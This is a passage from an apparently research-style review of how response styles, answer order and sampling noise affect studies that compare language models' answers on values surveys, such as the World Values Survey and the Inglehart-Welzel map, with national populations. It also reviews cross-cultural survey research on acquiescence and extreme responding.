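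Of these measures, correlation across items is the least affected by differences in response style. Stretching or shifting all the answers equally doesn't change it, as long as they don't run into the ends of the scale. *Plausible but Not Valid* treats this as a weakness, because correlation can't show that a model's answers crowd towards the centre. Correlation also discards real differences in conviction, and when a model's answers are all very close to the midpoint, it depends on tiny differences between them.

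Mixed scale lengths can undermine this protection. A respondent who always chooses the middle of the scale scores about 2.5 on four-point items and 5.5 on ten-point items. That respondent's raw answers will correlate with those of any country whose answers are also higher on the longer scales. Rescaling all items to a common range before the comparison removes this source of correlation.

Recoding cancels acquiescence in a balanced test's total score, but it can also let acquiescence affect a correlation. Suppose a model and a country respond to six agreement statements about religion, three forward-keyed and three reverse-keyed. Measured as degrees of religiosity, the model's opinions are 3.2, 3.0 and 2.8 on each set of three, and the country's are 2.8, 3.0 and 3.2, so the correlation is -1. If both add half a point of agreement to every answer, the raw answers still correlate at -1. But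 once the researcher flips the reverse-keyed answers, the extra half point counts as more religiosity on three items and less on the other three. The model's recoded answers are 3.7, 3.5, 3.3, 2.7, 2.5 and 2.3, the country's are 3.3, 3.5, 3.7, 2.3, 2.5 and 2.7, and the correlation is +0.81.

Half a point is a large shift. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites survey researcher Jon Krosnick's estimate that the effect in people is around 10%. If that means one person in ten ticks 4 where they would otherwise tick 2, the national average rises by 0.2 points. A shift of that size would still raise the correlation in the example from -1 to +0.20, though only because the opinions differ so little from item to item.

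Standardising each item across countries does not remove a country's tendency to choose extreme answers or to favour one end of the scale. It can also exaggerate the effect of a model's response style, depending on which spread is used. Tao and colleagues divide by the spread of individual people's answers, whereas Nguyen and Ahmad divide by the spread of country means, which is smaller. A model whose response style puts it one point from the average therefore appears further from it under Nguyen and Ahmad's method.

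### Which styles can reach the map

The ten items behind the Inglehart-Welzel map come in seven formats, and a response style can affect an item only if its format allows it. The table combines the wording and axes in *Inglehart’s values* with the answer options that Tao and colleagues gave their models.

| Item | Main axis | Answers | Room for extreme or midpoint responding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of God | Traditional–secular | 1 to 10 | Yes, with 5 or 6 as the middle |
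| Abortion | Traditional–secular | 1 to 10 | Yes, with 5 or 6 as the middle |
| National pride | Traditional–secular | Four grades | Yes, but no middle option |
| Respect for authority | Traditional–secular | Good thing, don't mind, bad thing | Yes |
| Autonomy index | Traditional–secular | Up to five of eleven qualities | No |
| Homosexuality | Survival–self-expression | 1 to 10 | Yes, with 5 or 6 as the middle |
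| Happiness | Survival–self-expression | Four grades | Yes, but no middle option |
| Signing petitions | Survival–self-expression | Have done, might do, would never do | Some, with "might do" as the middle |
| Trust in people | Survival–self-expression | Two options | No |
| Post-materialist index | Survival–self-expression | First and second choice of four goals | No |

None of the ten items asks for agreement with a statement, so acquiescence in the strict sense cannot affect the answers. The closest item asks whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing. A respondent who approved of whatever the interviewer mentioned would say yes, which counts as a traditional answer and moves the respondent away from the rich Western countries on the map. Acquiescence is therefore a poor explanation for a model's Western position on this map, though it could still affect comparisons that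 use agreement items from the WVS or the ESS.

The autonomy index even corrects for respondents who tick too many boxes. *World Value Survey Data* explains that the index weighs mentions of independence and determination against mentions of religious faith and obedience, so someone who names all four qualities or none of them scores zero.

Midpoint responding has more scope, and it would tend to make a respondent look secular. In much of the world, a middling rating of God's importance is enough to do this. For the question on authority, the codebook in IHSN's *World Values Survey Official Aggregate 1981-2008* (2013), an entry in an online catalogue of surveys, shows 61.8% of answers at "good thing", 25.4% at "don't mind" and 12.8% at "bad thing". These percentages come from raw case counts and don't estimate any population, but they suggest that a respondent who always picked "don't mind"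 would also look more secular than most people.

The effects of a preference for low numbers would partly cancel out, because a 1 means very happy or very proud of one's nation on some questions, but on others it means that God is not at all important or that homosexuality is never justifiable.

Extreme and midpoint responding can affect answers to four of the five items that mainly define the traditional–secular axis, but only three for the survival–self-expression axis, and only one of those three has a long scale. Tao and colleagues' five models scored similarly on self-expression but varied on the secular axis. If a shared tendency to choose middle answers had put them near Western Europe, we might expect more agreement on the secular axis. This is weak evidence that item content influenced the models' positions, since every item carries some weight on both axes and the inference from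 answer formats is untested.

### A precedent from the American census

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) showed how a lack of opinions can look like closeness to particular groups. The researchers put 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey to 43 models, from small versions of GPT-2 up to GPT-4. The U.S. Census Bureau uses this survey to collect facts such as sex, education, health insurance and income. Like Santurkar and colleagues, the researchers recorded the probability each model assigned to each answer letter. They compared these probabilities with the answers of about 3.2 million people.

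Every model was substantially biased towards or, less often, against the answer labelled A. To correct for this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues kept the letters in alphabetical order but asked each question with the answers in every possible order, or in a large sample of orders when there were too many, and averaged each answer's probability across the orders. In their illustration, a model gives A a probability of about 0.8 whether it stands for "yes" or "no", so the two answers have nearly equal probabilities after averaging. The correction removes a preference for a letter or a position in the list, but it would not remove a preference for agreeing or for the middle option of a rating scale, because those depend on what the options say.

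A preference for the letter A could also affect a model's position on the map. In Tao and colleagues' prompts, option A was "most people can be trusted" on the trust question and having signed a petition on the petition question. Both answers count towards self-expression, and all ten prompts kept the answers in this order. A bias towards A would therefore move a model towards the Western side of the map without reflecting any opinion. This inference from the prompts has not yet been tested.

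After the correction, the models without further training on instructions or human feedback gave nearly equal probabilities to the possible answers on every census question. The models with such training varied more from question to question but were not consistently closer to the American population. All of them were closer to an even spread of answers than to the United States as a whole or to any single state. Even GPT-4, the model most similar to people, was closer to the census than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

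Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then looked at which states the models matched best. They measured the spread of a state's answers to a question with $k$ options by normalised entropy,

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of people who choose option $i$. It is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when answers are spread evenly. The models consistently matched the states with the highest entropy best, regardless of their size or training. The ranking of states thus said more about the states than about the models.

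The same pattern offers another explanation for some of Santurkar and colleagues' results. They found that models without instruction training were closest to Americans who were moderate, had lower incomes, or were Protestant or Catholic, and far from people who were widowed or over 65. Using the same surveys, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the well-matched groups spread their answers more evenly across the answer options than other income, political or religious groups did. Widowed people and people over 65 spread their answers the least evenly of any marital-status or age group.

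They also extended the analysis to 60 national populations, using about 2,300 questions from the WVS and Pew Research's Global Attitudes Surveys. Alignment again rose with the entropy of a nation's answers, especially after the correction for answer order. But this doesn't establish that models seem close to nations that use rating scales the way the models do. Entropy measures how much a nation's people differ from one another, and is a poor measure of how each of them uses a scale. On a five-option item, a country where everyone picks the middle has an entropy of 0, and one split evenly between the two ends has an entropy of 0.43. If a whole nation tended to choose the midpoint, its entropy would therefore be lower, and it would look less like a model that spreads its probabilities evenly.

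The trend also doesn't explain the Western placement by itself. It could do so only if the rich Western countries also had the most evenly spread answers. Tao and colleagues' results placed OpenAI's models near Finland and Sweden, but the national comparison left those models out because of the cost.

The link with entropy may also depend on how varied a model's own answers are, since a model that settles on one answer will do badly wherever people are divided. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) told GPT-3.5-Turbo to answer as members of various groups. The more evenly people's answers to a question were spread, the more groups the model failed to match. This result compares questions, whereas Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared populations, so both findings can hold.

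Some recent models usually give the same answer when a question is repeated. In Wightman and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same reply in all 20 runs to 77% of the questions it answered. Such a model is clearly not choosing evenly at random among the options. It could still be favoring the midpoint, since a respondent that always picks the middle option is also perfectly consistent.

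## The view that models' questionnaire answers show neither

Some researchers think that models' answers depend too much on wording, answer order and chance, or differ too much from those of any human population, to show either Western values or a Western way of using rating scales. Every closeness score produces a nearest country, even for a model that answers at random, and these researchers think that much of the published ranking arises in this way.

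### Noise on the cultural map

Nguyen and Ahmad tested this on the Inglehart-Welzel map. They built the map from the 88 countries with complete data on all ten items, then gave the items to twelve models, from small open ones to GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model answered every question under 30 system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a question. Each prompt paired one of three tones (neutral, friendly or combative) with one of ten descriptions of the respondent, such as an average person or a world citizen. They also repeated one neutral prompt ten times with different random seeds.

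For each model $m$ and question $q$, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

$$\mathrm{NSR}(m,q)=\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}(m,q)+\sigma_{\text{prompt}}(m,q)}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}(q)}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the standard deviation of the ten repeated answers, $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ that of the answers to the 30 prompts, and $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$ that of the models' mean answers to the question. Refusals left three of the 120 model-question pairs without a ratio. The ratio was above 1, meaning more noise than signal, for 49 (42%) of the other 117. The median ratio was 0.87 and the highest was 5.56. GPT-4o had a ratio above 1 on six of the ten questions, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on two.

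The formula is strict because adding two standard deviations overstates the total noise when the two sources are independent. If both are 0.5 and the signal is 0.9, the ratio is 1.11, but it would be 0.79 if the noise were calculated as the square root of the summed squares. Nguyen and Ahmad chose the sum as an upper bound. Claude's ratios, however, are probably too low because the settings they used for it allowed no random variation.

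The choice of signal matters more here, because the signal is the spread between models rather than between countries. Suppose twelve models all rate the justifiability of homosexuality at about 9, with a spread of 0.2 between them, and each varies by 0.3 from prompt to prompt. The ratio of noise to signal is 1.5, yet every model is reliably closer to a country that averages 8 than to one that averages 2. Conversely, if the models disagree widely, a model can pass the test even though its noise exceeds the gap between two countries. The 42% therefore measures how often noise makes it hard to tell models apart on one question. Measuring how often noise would lead a researcher to the wrong country would require dividing the noise by the spread between countries.

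Nguyen and Ahmad's results for whole map positions are more relevant to comparisons with countries. Changing only the tone of the prompt moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 map units, the largest shift of any model, while Qwen2.5-3B, a small Chinese model, never moved more than 0.11. For comparison, Tao and colleagues placed GPT-4o 0.20 units from Finland, 0.45 from Switzerland and 4.10 from Jordan. A shift can't change a model's distance to any country by more than the shift's own length. GPT-4o would therefore have to move at least 0.125 units before it could be closer to Switzerland than to Finland, and at least 1.95 before it could be closer to Jordan. A shift as long as Mistral's could bring it closer to Jordan only if it pointed almost straight at Jordan. On average, both the friendly and the combative tone moved models away from Jordan, towards secular and self-expression values.

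Consistent answers don't guarantee a resemblance to people either. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-3B tied for the lowest median ratio, 0.00, but they were 7.1 units apart on the map, further than the largest distance between a model and a country in Tao and colleagues' results (5.14). Both models are in the self-expression half of the map, so "Western" in this sense covers some very different sets of answers.

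Two models could not be given a position because they refused to answer certain questions. Llama 3.1-8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion under every prompt, and AceGPT-7B, a model built for Arabic, refused the one on national pride. Nguyen and Ahmad point out that contested questions like these best distinguish countries and are also the most likely to trigger refusals.

### Stability, extrapolation and steering

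*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examined three assumptions behind comparing models with countries, using five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The assumptions were stability (the answers hold when the format changes), extrapolability (closeness to a culture on a few issues predicts closeness on others) and steerability (a prompt can make a model answer as people from a given culture do).

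The stability test used 180 questions with four-point scales and human answers from 15 countries. It reversed the order of the options or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. With answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114, and the effect of a format change was often larger. The spread between countries is a better yardstick for this question than the spread between models. Still, one standard deviation is a modest gap, and an error of that size could easily reorder countries in the middle of the range but is less likely to swap those at the two ends.

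A second stability test avoided direct questions about values. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters in contrasting cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and asked the models which applicants they preferred. Asking the models for reasons before the rating had an effect of 0.77 on the preference between long-term and short-term orientation. Switching between four-, five- and six-point scales had effects below 0.09 on every cultural dimension, though Khan and colleagues calculated these effects with a slightly different formula.

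To test extrapolability, the researchers had each model answer a 24-question survey as people from 13 different countries. They grouped the 65 countries by their scores on all six of the survey's cultural dimensions, then regrouped them using only some of the dimensions. With few dimensions, the two groupings matched little better than chance. Groupings based on real people's answers matched no better, so the weakness comes from short questionnaires rather than from models in particular. The ten-item map has the same weakness, so a model placed near Finland on it may be far from Finland on other subjects.

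In the steerability test, the models answered as people from each of the 15 countries. With a persona prompt from earlier research, the average distance between models and people was 6.14 times the average distance between countries. A prompt optimised on half of the questions reduced this ratio to 1.94. Part of the gap is probably arithmetical, because country figures summarise many people and so differ less from one another than single respondents do.

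Newer models do somewhat better. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 WVS questions to GPT-5.4 and three other models for 13 combinations of language and country. GPT-5.4's average distance from a country's answers fell from 0.344 to 0.313 when they told it to answer as a person from that country, and to 0.270 when they asked it to predict such a person's answer. The distance could not reach zero on any question on which a country's people disagreed, because the model gave only one answer each time.

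Khan and colleagues also showed how much a middle option can change a model's answers. Earlier research had found that GPT-4o valued human lives differently by country when it had to choose between them. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, GPT-4o again preferred some countries to others among the 11 compared. On a five-point scale, it chose "no preference" in every comparison. This could be midpoint responding, but a respondent who believed that all lives have equal value would also answer this way.

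### Forced choices and free answers

If fixed options cause some of the instability, free answers might be a better guide. In *Break the Checkbox*, Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025) put the ten map questions to five models in four ways. In two, they listed the answer options, in either the original or reverse order. In the other two, they left the options out and either demanded a clear stance or invited the model to express itself freely. They also used persona prompts to have the models answer as people from Germany, Bangladesh or the United States. GPT-4o then matched the open answers to the survey's options, and its matches agreed with the researchers' own for about 96% of the 200 answers they checked.

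The table gives the scores for the United States, where 100 means perfect agreement and near misses earn partial credit.

| Model | Original order | Reversed order | Clear stance demanded | Free expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.0 | 63.3 | 64.4 | 65.8 |
| GPT-4 | 73.9 | 49.4 | 63.4 | 74.4 |
| Llama 3.3 | 46.7 | 45.6 | 77.8 | 75.8 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 46.7 | 49.4 | 62.4 | 44.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.6 | 67.8 | 75.8 | 73.8 |

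With English prompts and the answer options in their original order, GPT-4 matched Americans better than Germans, scoring 73.9 and 68.9 respectively. Reversing the options changed the scores to 49.4 for Americans and 74.7 for Germans. With only ten questions, though, a single changed answer can move a score by up to 10 points.

Kabir and colleagues concluded that models align better with human cultures when they can answer freely. The table partly supports this, since four of the five models scored higher when asked for a clear stance than when given the original options. For Germany, however, three of the five scored lower in the same comparison, again with English prompts. Free answers also bring back the problem of refusals. When the models were invited to express themselves as Americans, 7% of their answers fitted none of the options, mostly on questions about God and abortion. Kabir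 and colleagues read these replies as typical of secular, self-expressive societies, but training to avoid controversy would explain them equally well.

### Consistent answers unlike people's

Libovický asked four small open models 143 WVS questions and varied how they produced their answers. When Mistral 2 reasoned before answering and chose its words partly at random, its mean squared difference from the United States was 0.022, about the same as between some Western countries. When it reasoned but always chose the most likely next word, the difference was 0.188, nearly three times that between Germany and Iran. Libovický found that a stable estimate required about 100 repetitions, while most earlier studies used one to ten.

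Even when a model's average answers matched a country's well, the correlations between its answers differed from those between people's. People's answers are loosely correlated. For example, those who want religion to play a stronger role in society may be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický treated each run of a model as one respondent, calculated the correlation between every pair of questions, and measured how far the resulting table was from a country's. Countries were between 0.64 and 0.95 apart, while models were roughly 1.1 to 2.1 away from people. Mistral 2 scored 1.62 in the setup that had matched American averages best, and its answers were more strongly correlated with one another than people's are.

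Libovický interprets this as a sign of overly rigid, simplified opinions, but a response style could also contribute. If some runs of a model tend towards high numbers on every question and others towards low ones, all the answers will rise and fall together from run to run, whatever the model's opinions. The result is therefore stronger evidence that models don't answer like people than that they have no response style.

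*Machine Bias* (2025), on the use of models in place of opinion-poll respondents, goes further, reporting that models' answers on each topic are strongly biased but vary little, and that the bias changes at random from one topic to the next. Such a model would match no population across a whole questionnaire. This conflicts with both of the other interpretations, since shared values should bring a model near the same countries on most topics, and a response style should tilt its answers the same way on all of them. But the bias doesn't look random in Vicario and colleagues' study, where GPT-4o-mini was strict on all four civic offences and near WEIRD averages on all five questions about sex, family and euthanasia.

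### Random noise and constant style

Noise and response style affect a ranking of countries differently. Take answers on a scale from 0 to 1, and let a model's answer to question $q$ be an opinion $m_q$ plus a constant tilt $s$ and random noise with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Its expected mean squared difference from a country with answers $c_q$ is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_q (m_q-c_q)^2+\sigma^2+s^2+2s(\bar m-\bar c)$$

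The noise term $\sigma^2$ is the same for every country, so on average it doesn't change the ranking. But in any single run, noise can swap two countries, especially if they are close together. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.15, the noise is normally distributed and the questionnaire has ten items. Given the differences Libovický found between countries, a model with exactly American opinions would come out closer to Britain in about 16% of runs, and one with exactly German opinions would come out closer to Iran in about 0.3%. Averaging ten repetitions would reduce the 16% to less than 0.1%.

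The last term, $2s(\bar m-\bar c)$, differs between countries because $\bar c$ is the country's average answer over all questions. A model that tilts upwards moves closer to countries whose people give high numbers. With a tilt of 0.1 and two countries whose averages differ by 0.05, the comparison shifts by 0.01 towards the country with the higher average. This shift is slightly larger than the difference between the United States and Britain, and repeating the questions doesn't reduce the shift.

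If different prompt wordings push answers in different directions, averaging over many wordings will mostly cancel out their effects. But the order of the options can have a constant effect. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the scale changed average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the original order gave the higher value in every group the models imitated. Repeating the questions in the original order would not remove this bias. To correct for it, the study reversed the scale for half of the answers.

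However, noise can bias a model's average answer. A model whose usual answer is 1 on a ten-point scale can only err upwards, so noise pulls its average towards the middle, much as midpoint responding would. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues observed an extreme case in models whose answers were spread almost evenly across the options and so matched the most evenly divided populations.

### Why the Western placement recurs

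Those who believe the resemblance is real can reply that the broad order of countries is stable, even though a model's exact position may not be. A shift that puts a model closer to Switzerland than to Finland will usually leave it much closer to both than to Jordan. Studies with different models, questions and prompts also repeatedly place models near Western countries. The average position of the ten models Nguyen and Ahmad mapped was only 0.39 units from the reference point they took from Tao and colleagues. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) covered 20 countries and found the United States closest across all models by a wide margin.

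The amount of noise also varies. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports that when the prompt was reworded, answers to a 40-item version of the PVQ varied with a standard deviation of 9.3% of the mean, which it calls a moderate effect. Among the ten recent models Wightman and colleagues tested, 5% to 25% of repeated answers differed from the model's most common one. These models still matched richer and more Western European countries better after the researchers accounted for variation between runs.

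On the map, this recurrence is weaker evidence than it may seem. Random answers average out near the middle of each scale, so noise alone could move many models towards the Western countries, just as midpoint responding could. Neither noise nor a preference for the middle of the scale can explain why GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-7B and Phi3-Mini consistently rated homosexuality 10 out of 10 for justifiability. A preference for end points could explain why they chose an extreme, but not why all four chose the tolerant one.

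Recurrence also can't separate values from style in general, because models trained on similar text and feedback could share either.

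## How countries differ in response style, and whether the difference is error or culture

Survey researchers agree that people in different nations use rating scales differently, but they disagree about how much, why, and whether to treat the differences as errors.

### Regional patterns

Of the response styles, acquiescence varies most clearly by region. *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (Harzing, 2022) summarises Harzing's mail survey of 26 countries, published in 2006. People in Northern and Western Europe agreed less and disagreed more than people in Southern Europe and most Latin American countries, with France in between. Japan had the lowest agreement and the highest disagreement of all 26. Respondents in China and Hong Kong showed medium agreement but seldom disagreed.

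Two other studies link acquiescence with poverty. Meisenberg and Williams (2008), in *Are acquiescent and extreme response styles related to low intelligence and education?*, measured both styles with WVS data and found them most common in less developed countries. Johnson, Kulesa and colleagues (2005), in *The Relation Between Culture and Response Styles*, counted how often people agreed with both positively and negatively worded items on similar content. Smith, Vignoles and colleagues (2016), in *Individual and culture-level components of survey response styles*, report that this measure covered 10 nations and that agreeing with both was more common where national income was low.

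Researchers often compare response styles with scores for national culture that Geert Hofstede derived from surveys of IBM employees in the 1970s. Most find more acquiescence in collectivist countries, where people are more closely bound to their groups, than in individualist ones. Their findings conflict on Hofstede's other dimensions. For example, power distance (acceptance of inequality) and uncertainty avoidance (dislike of ambiguity) were both associated with more acquiescence in Harzing's survey but less in Johnson and colleagues' survey.

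Differences between countries in extreme responding are harder to map. Mõttus, Allik and colleagues (2012) report in *The Effect of Response Style on Self-Reported Conscientiousness Across 20 Countries* that Chen, Lee and Stevenson (1995) found that American students chose the ends of scales more often than Japanese and Chinese students did. Van Herk, Poortinga and Verhallen (2004) found that, among people in six European countries, Greeks were the most likely to give extreme answers.

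Mõttus and colleagues' study is better designed to separate style from opinion. They asked 2,965 university students in 20 countries to rate the same 30 fictional people, described in short vignettes as anything from very careless to very conscientious. Because everyone rated the same people, differences between those people could not explain why students in some countries chose the end points of the scale more often. Students in Hong Kong, South Korea, Germany and Japan chose them least often. Students in Benin, Senegal, Burkina Faso, South Africa, Malaysia, the Philippines and Poland were among those who chose them most often, while the United States, Australia and most European countries fell in the middle.

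However, the study's three Chinese samples included both the lowest rate of extreme answers among all 22 samples (Hong Kong) and the highest (the north-eastern city of Changchun). This makes the idea of a "Chinese response style" doubtful, though differences in translation may have contributed to the gap. Findings for Poland are also inconsistent, since its students were among the most extreme in this study but Poles seldom chose the extreme positive answer in Harzing's survey.

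Studies also disagree about whether extreme responding is more common in individualist cultures. Smith and Fischer (2008), as Smith and colleagues report, compared business managers in 38 nations and found more of it in individualist ones. Van Dijk, Datema and colleagues (2009), in *Acquiescence and Extremity in Cross-National Surveys*, found a weak negative correlation with individualism (-.29). Their strongest correlation was with uncertainty avoidance (.64), which makes some sense because an end point is the least ambiguous answer.

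Fewer studies have measured midpoint responding. In Harzing's survey, it was highest in Japan and also high in China and Hong Kong. Malaysia and India showed the reverse of the Chinese pattern on nearly every measure. Within Eastern Europe, Russians and Poles seldom chose the midpoint, but Bulgarians and Lithuanians often did.

### The size of the differences

One measure of the size of these differences is the share of variation between respondents that comes from differences between countries. Villar (2009), in *Agreement answer scale design for multilingual surveys*, calculated this share for the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), in which research teams in more than 40 countries ask the same questions about a different topic each year. She used five surveys from 1999 to 2004, each with 9 to 29 agreement items. Van Dijk and colleagues used earlier ISSP surveys and gave positively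 and negatively worded items equal weight. Smith and colleagues surveyed 7,122 adults from 55 cultural groups in 33 nations.

| Study | Acquiescence | Extreme responding | Midpoint responding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villar, five surveys | 8–20% | 12–29% | 8–12% |
| Van Dijk and colleagues, five topics in 16 countries | 4–23% | 3–20% | not measured |
| Smith and colleagues, two question formats | 25% | 26–28% | not measured |
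| Mõttus and colleagues, identical vignettes | not measured | 8% | 6% |

Most of the variation is therefore between people in the same country. The estimates for extreme responding are lowest where the design best removes differences of opinion, which suggests that some of the larger estimates partly reflect real differences of opinion. But the samples also differ. Mõttus and colleagues tested only students, who resemble one another more than whole populations do, while Smith and colleagues chose groups within nations because they were distinct.

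The size of national differences also depends on the topic. Van Dijk and colleagues found that country accounted for 23% of the variation in acquiescence on questions about family but only 4% on questions about government. They had predicted larger national differences on topics that people find personally relevant. Social inequality did not fit this prediction. A small Dutch sample rated it as relevant as family, but country accounted for only 6% of the variation.

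Fischer, Fontaine and colleagues (2009), in *An Examination of Acquiescent Response Styles in Cross-Cultural Research*, used a different method and found a smaller effect. They collected national averages on 18 measures, including anxiety, self-esteem, commitment to one's employer and the behaviour of leaders. If people in some countries tend to agree more, those countries should score high on every measure, whatever its subject. The average rank correlation between pairs of measures was .096 (95% confidence interval .046 to .146), and they concluded that acquiescence has a small but systematic effect.

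That estimate could be too high or too low. The measures included three kinds of workplace fairness, which would correlate even without acquiescence. On the other hand, anxiety and self-esteem should correlate negatively, and the self-esteem scale has equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, so acquiescence cancels out of its average.

The result seems to conflict with an earlier one. As Smith and colleagues report, Smith (2004) estimated national acquiescence from seven large surveys and found that estimates from different surveys mostly correlated at between .5 and .7. But those estimates were averages over many unrelated items, whereas Fischer and colleagues compared one measure with another. Suppose each measure correlates with every other at $r$ because of a common tilt. Two separate averages, each over $k$ such measures, will then correlate at

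$$R = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

With $r = .096$, the correlation is .52 for averages over 10 measures and .66 for averages over 18, so both results can be right. Opinions on unrelated subjects tend to cancel out in an average, while a tilt towards agreement accumulates. Acquiescence could thus account for much of the difference between a model's overall average and a country's, even if opinions account for most of the gaps on individual items.

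Style also matters more for national averages than for individuals, because a habit shared by most members of a large sample doesn't average out as personal quirks do. Mõttus and colleagues had the same students rate their own conscientiousness, then adjusted those ratings for the styles visible in the vignettes. Individuals' scores barely changed, with a correlation of .98 between the original and adjusted scores. The correlation between the original and adjusted rankings of samples was only .68. Hong Kong rose 11 places and Germany 8, while Malaysia and Changchun each fell 7.

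Villar's figures also give a rough idea of what style could do to a closeness score. On a five-point scale, an end point is two steps from the middle and the other options are one step away. If $E$ is the share of answers at the end points and $M$ the share at the midpoint, the average distance from the middle is

$$2E + (1 - E - M) = 1 + E - M$$

Across her five surveys, the standard deviation between countries was 8 to 13 percentage points for $E$ and 4 to 6 for $M$. If the two vary independently, the distance from the middle has a standard deviation of 0.09 to 0.14 points. For a model that always chose the midpoint, Sweden and Bulgaria would have to differ by 0.45 points in this distance to reproduce the gap in alignment that Wightman and colleagues found between them. That is three to five standard deviations, roughly the expected difference between the most and least extreme of 30 countries.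 Style could therefore produce the whole gap only if Sweden and Bulgaria were near opposite ends of the range, and ordinary differences in style would produce much smaller gaps.

### Schooling, language, labels and interviewers

Differences in schooling probably explain part of the national pattern in acquiescence. In all five of Villar's surveys, people with more years of education acquiesced less. Each extra year lowered her index by 0.008 to 0.017 points with other factors held constant, so ten more years would lower it by about 1 to 1.5 between-country standard deviations. Older people acquiesced more. Individualism on its own also predicted lower acquiescence in every survey, but after she controlled for age, education and gender, it was a significant predictor in only one. The link between individualism and acquiescence may therefore partly reflect differences in age and schooling between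 countries.

The evidence on extreme responding is less consistent. Meisenberg and Williams found more of it among older, poorer and less educated people in most world regions. Henninger and Plieninger (2020), in *Different styles, different times*, likewise conclude from earlier research that education seems to reduce it, but describe the effects of age and gender as inconsistent. But in Villar's surveys on the environment and family roles, more educated people chose the end points more often, perhaps because they held firmer opinions on those topics.

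Some national differences in response style come from how questionnaires were translated. The ISSP's English scale runs from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", but several countries translated the plain "agree" and "disagree" options as something weaker. Danish respondents, for example, saw a phrase meaning "partly agree". Someone who plainly agrees with a statement may find that too weak and choose "strongly agree" instead.

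In every survey, Villar found that the share of answers at the end points was 7 to 24 percentage points higher with weaker labels, before she adjusted for anything else. The weaker labels accounted for 28% to 67% of the variation between countries in extreme responding, but had no consistent effect on midpoint responding. Only six to eight countries used them in any one year, and countries chose their own translations, so some of the difference may come from other features of those countries. Still, a researcher who didn't check the translations could easily mistake the effect of the labels for a national habit.

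The problem may be smaller in the surveys researchers use to test models. Villar considered the WVS for her study but found too few items with such differences in labels. In the first three rounds of the ESS, only three or four countries had changed the labels.

The language of a questionnaire can also affect the answers. Harzing (2004), in *Does Language Influence Response Styles?*, gave students in 14 countries a questionnaire in either English or their own language and compared both groups with British students. Where the British and native-language answers differed, the English version changed the answers in 25 of 51 comparisons on cultural values, 16 of 34 on the ideal job and 5 of 21 on reasons for choosing courses. In 42 of those 46 cases, it moved them towards the British answers.

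Despite the title, this effect was mainly on the content of people's answers, because Harzing had first standardised each person's answers to remove differences in scale use. She later found that English questionnaires also reduce the differences between countries, though less on seven-point scales than on five-point ones.

People may agree more when an interviewer is present. In four of Villar's five surveys, countries that used interviewers had acquiescence scores 0.08 to 0.19 points higher than countries where people filled in the form themselves. After she accounted for demographic and cultural differences, the effect was clear in only one survey. The WVS mostly uses interviewers in every country, so interview mode is unlikely to explain much of the variation between countries.

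Changing the scale can reduce these effects without removing them. According to Harzing, seven-point scales produced fewer answers at the midpoint and end points than five-point scales, but did little to reduce national differences in agreement and disagreement. Asking people to rank the options removed both problems. Research Live's *Lost in translation?*, a report on a market-research study, recommends labelling every point of a five-point scale instead of only the two ends.

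### Error or a way of communicating

Some researchers treat response style as error because, by definition, an answer that people would give regardless of a question's content doesn't measure their views on that question. Translated labels and interviewers also affect response style, which supports this position because neither has much to do with what people in a country value. Meisenberg and Williams go further and link both extreme responding and acquiescence to low education or cognitive ability. At the country level, low average IQ best predicted extreme responding, and corruption best predicted acquiescence. This is weak evidence about causes because estimates of national IQ are often poor, and both national IQ and corruption are closely tied to poverty.

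Other researchers regard the same habits as part of a culture. Van Dijk and colleagues quote Smith (2004), who called acquiescence "an expression of the differing styles of communication that characterize specific national cultures". Where people avoid open disagreement to preserve harmony, they may also avoid it on a questionnaire. Their tendency to agree would then reveal something true about them, though not necessarily what they think about the subject of the question. Links with personality fit this view. *Response Styles and Personality Traits* cites research connecting extreme answers with decisiveness and intolerance of ambiguity, and midpoint answers with evasiveness, but notes that few studies have tested such links between countries.

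Smith and colleagues tested the cultural explanation in more detail. They measured seven aspects of how people see themselves in relation to others, such as whether they feel similar to or different from other people. They then measured response styles in two formats. One was a set of 19 statements rated on a six-point agreement scale, about half of them reverse-keyed. The other was the 21-item version of the PVQ.

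Acquiescence on the agreement scale was higher in groups that valued harmony, similarity to others and openness to influence, much as the cultural explanation predicts, but acquiescence on the PVQ was higher in groups that valued self-reliance and consistency. The two measures were barely related. Individuals who saw themselves as self-reliant, consistent and different from others were less likely to agree with statements but more likely to say that the people described in the PVQ were like them. Extreme responding, by contrast, was correlated across the two formats and had similar predictors in both.

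The two formats also asked about different subjects, which could explain some of this. Smith and colleagues reply that a difference in subject should have affected extreme responding too. That helps, but it doesn't settle the matter for acquiescence on the PVQ, which they measured by a person's average rating across all the values. Someone with a high average may care about many things. Fischer and colleagues found a similar complication in another test of values. Countries with high average ratings on that test also had more people who felt a social obligation to stay with their employer ($\rho = .70$).

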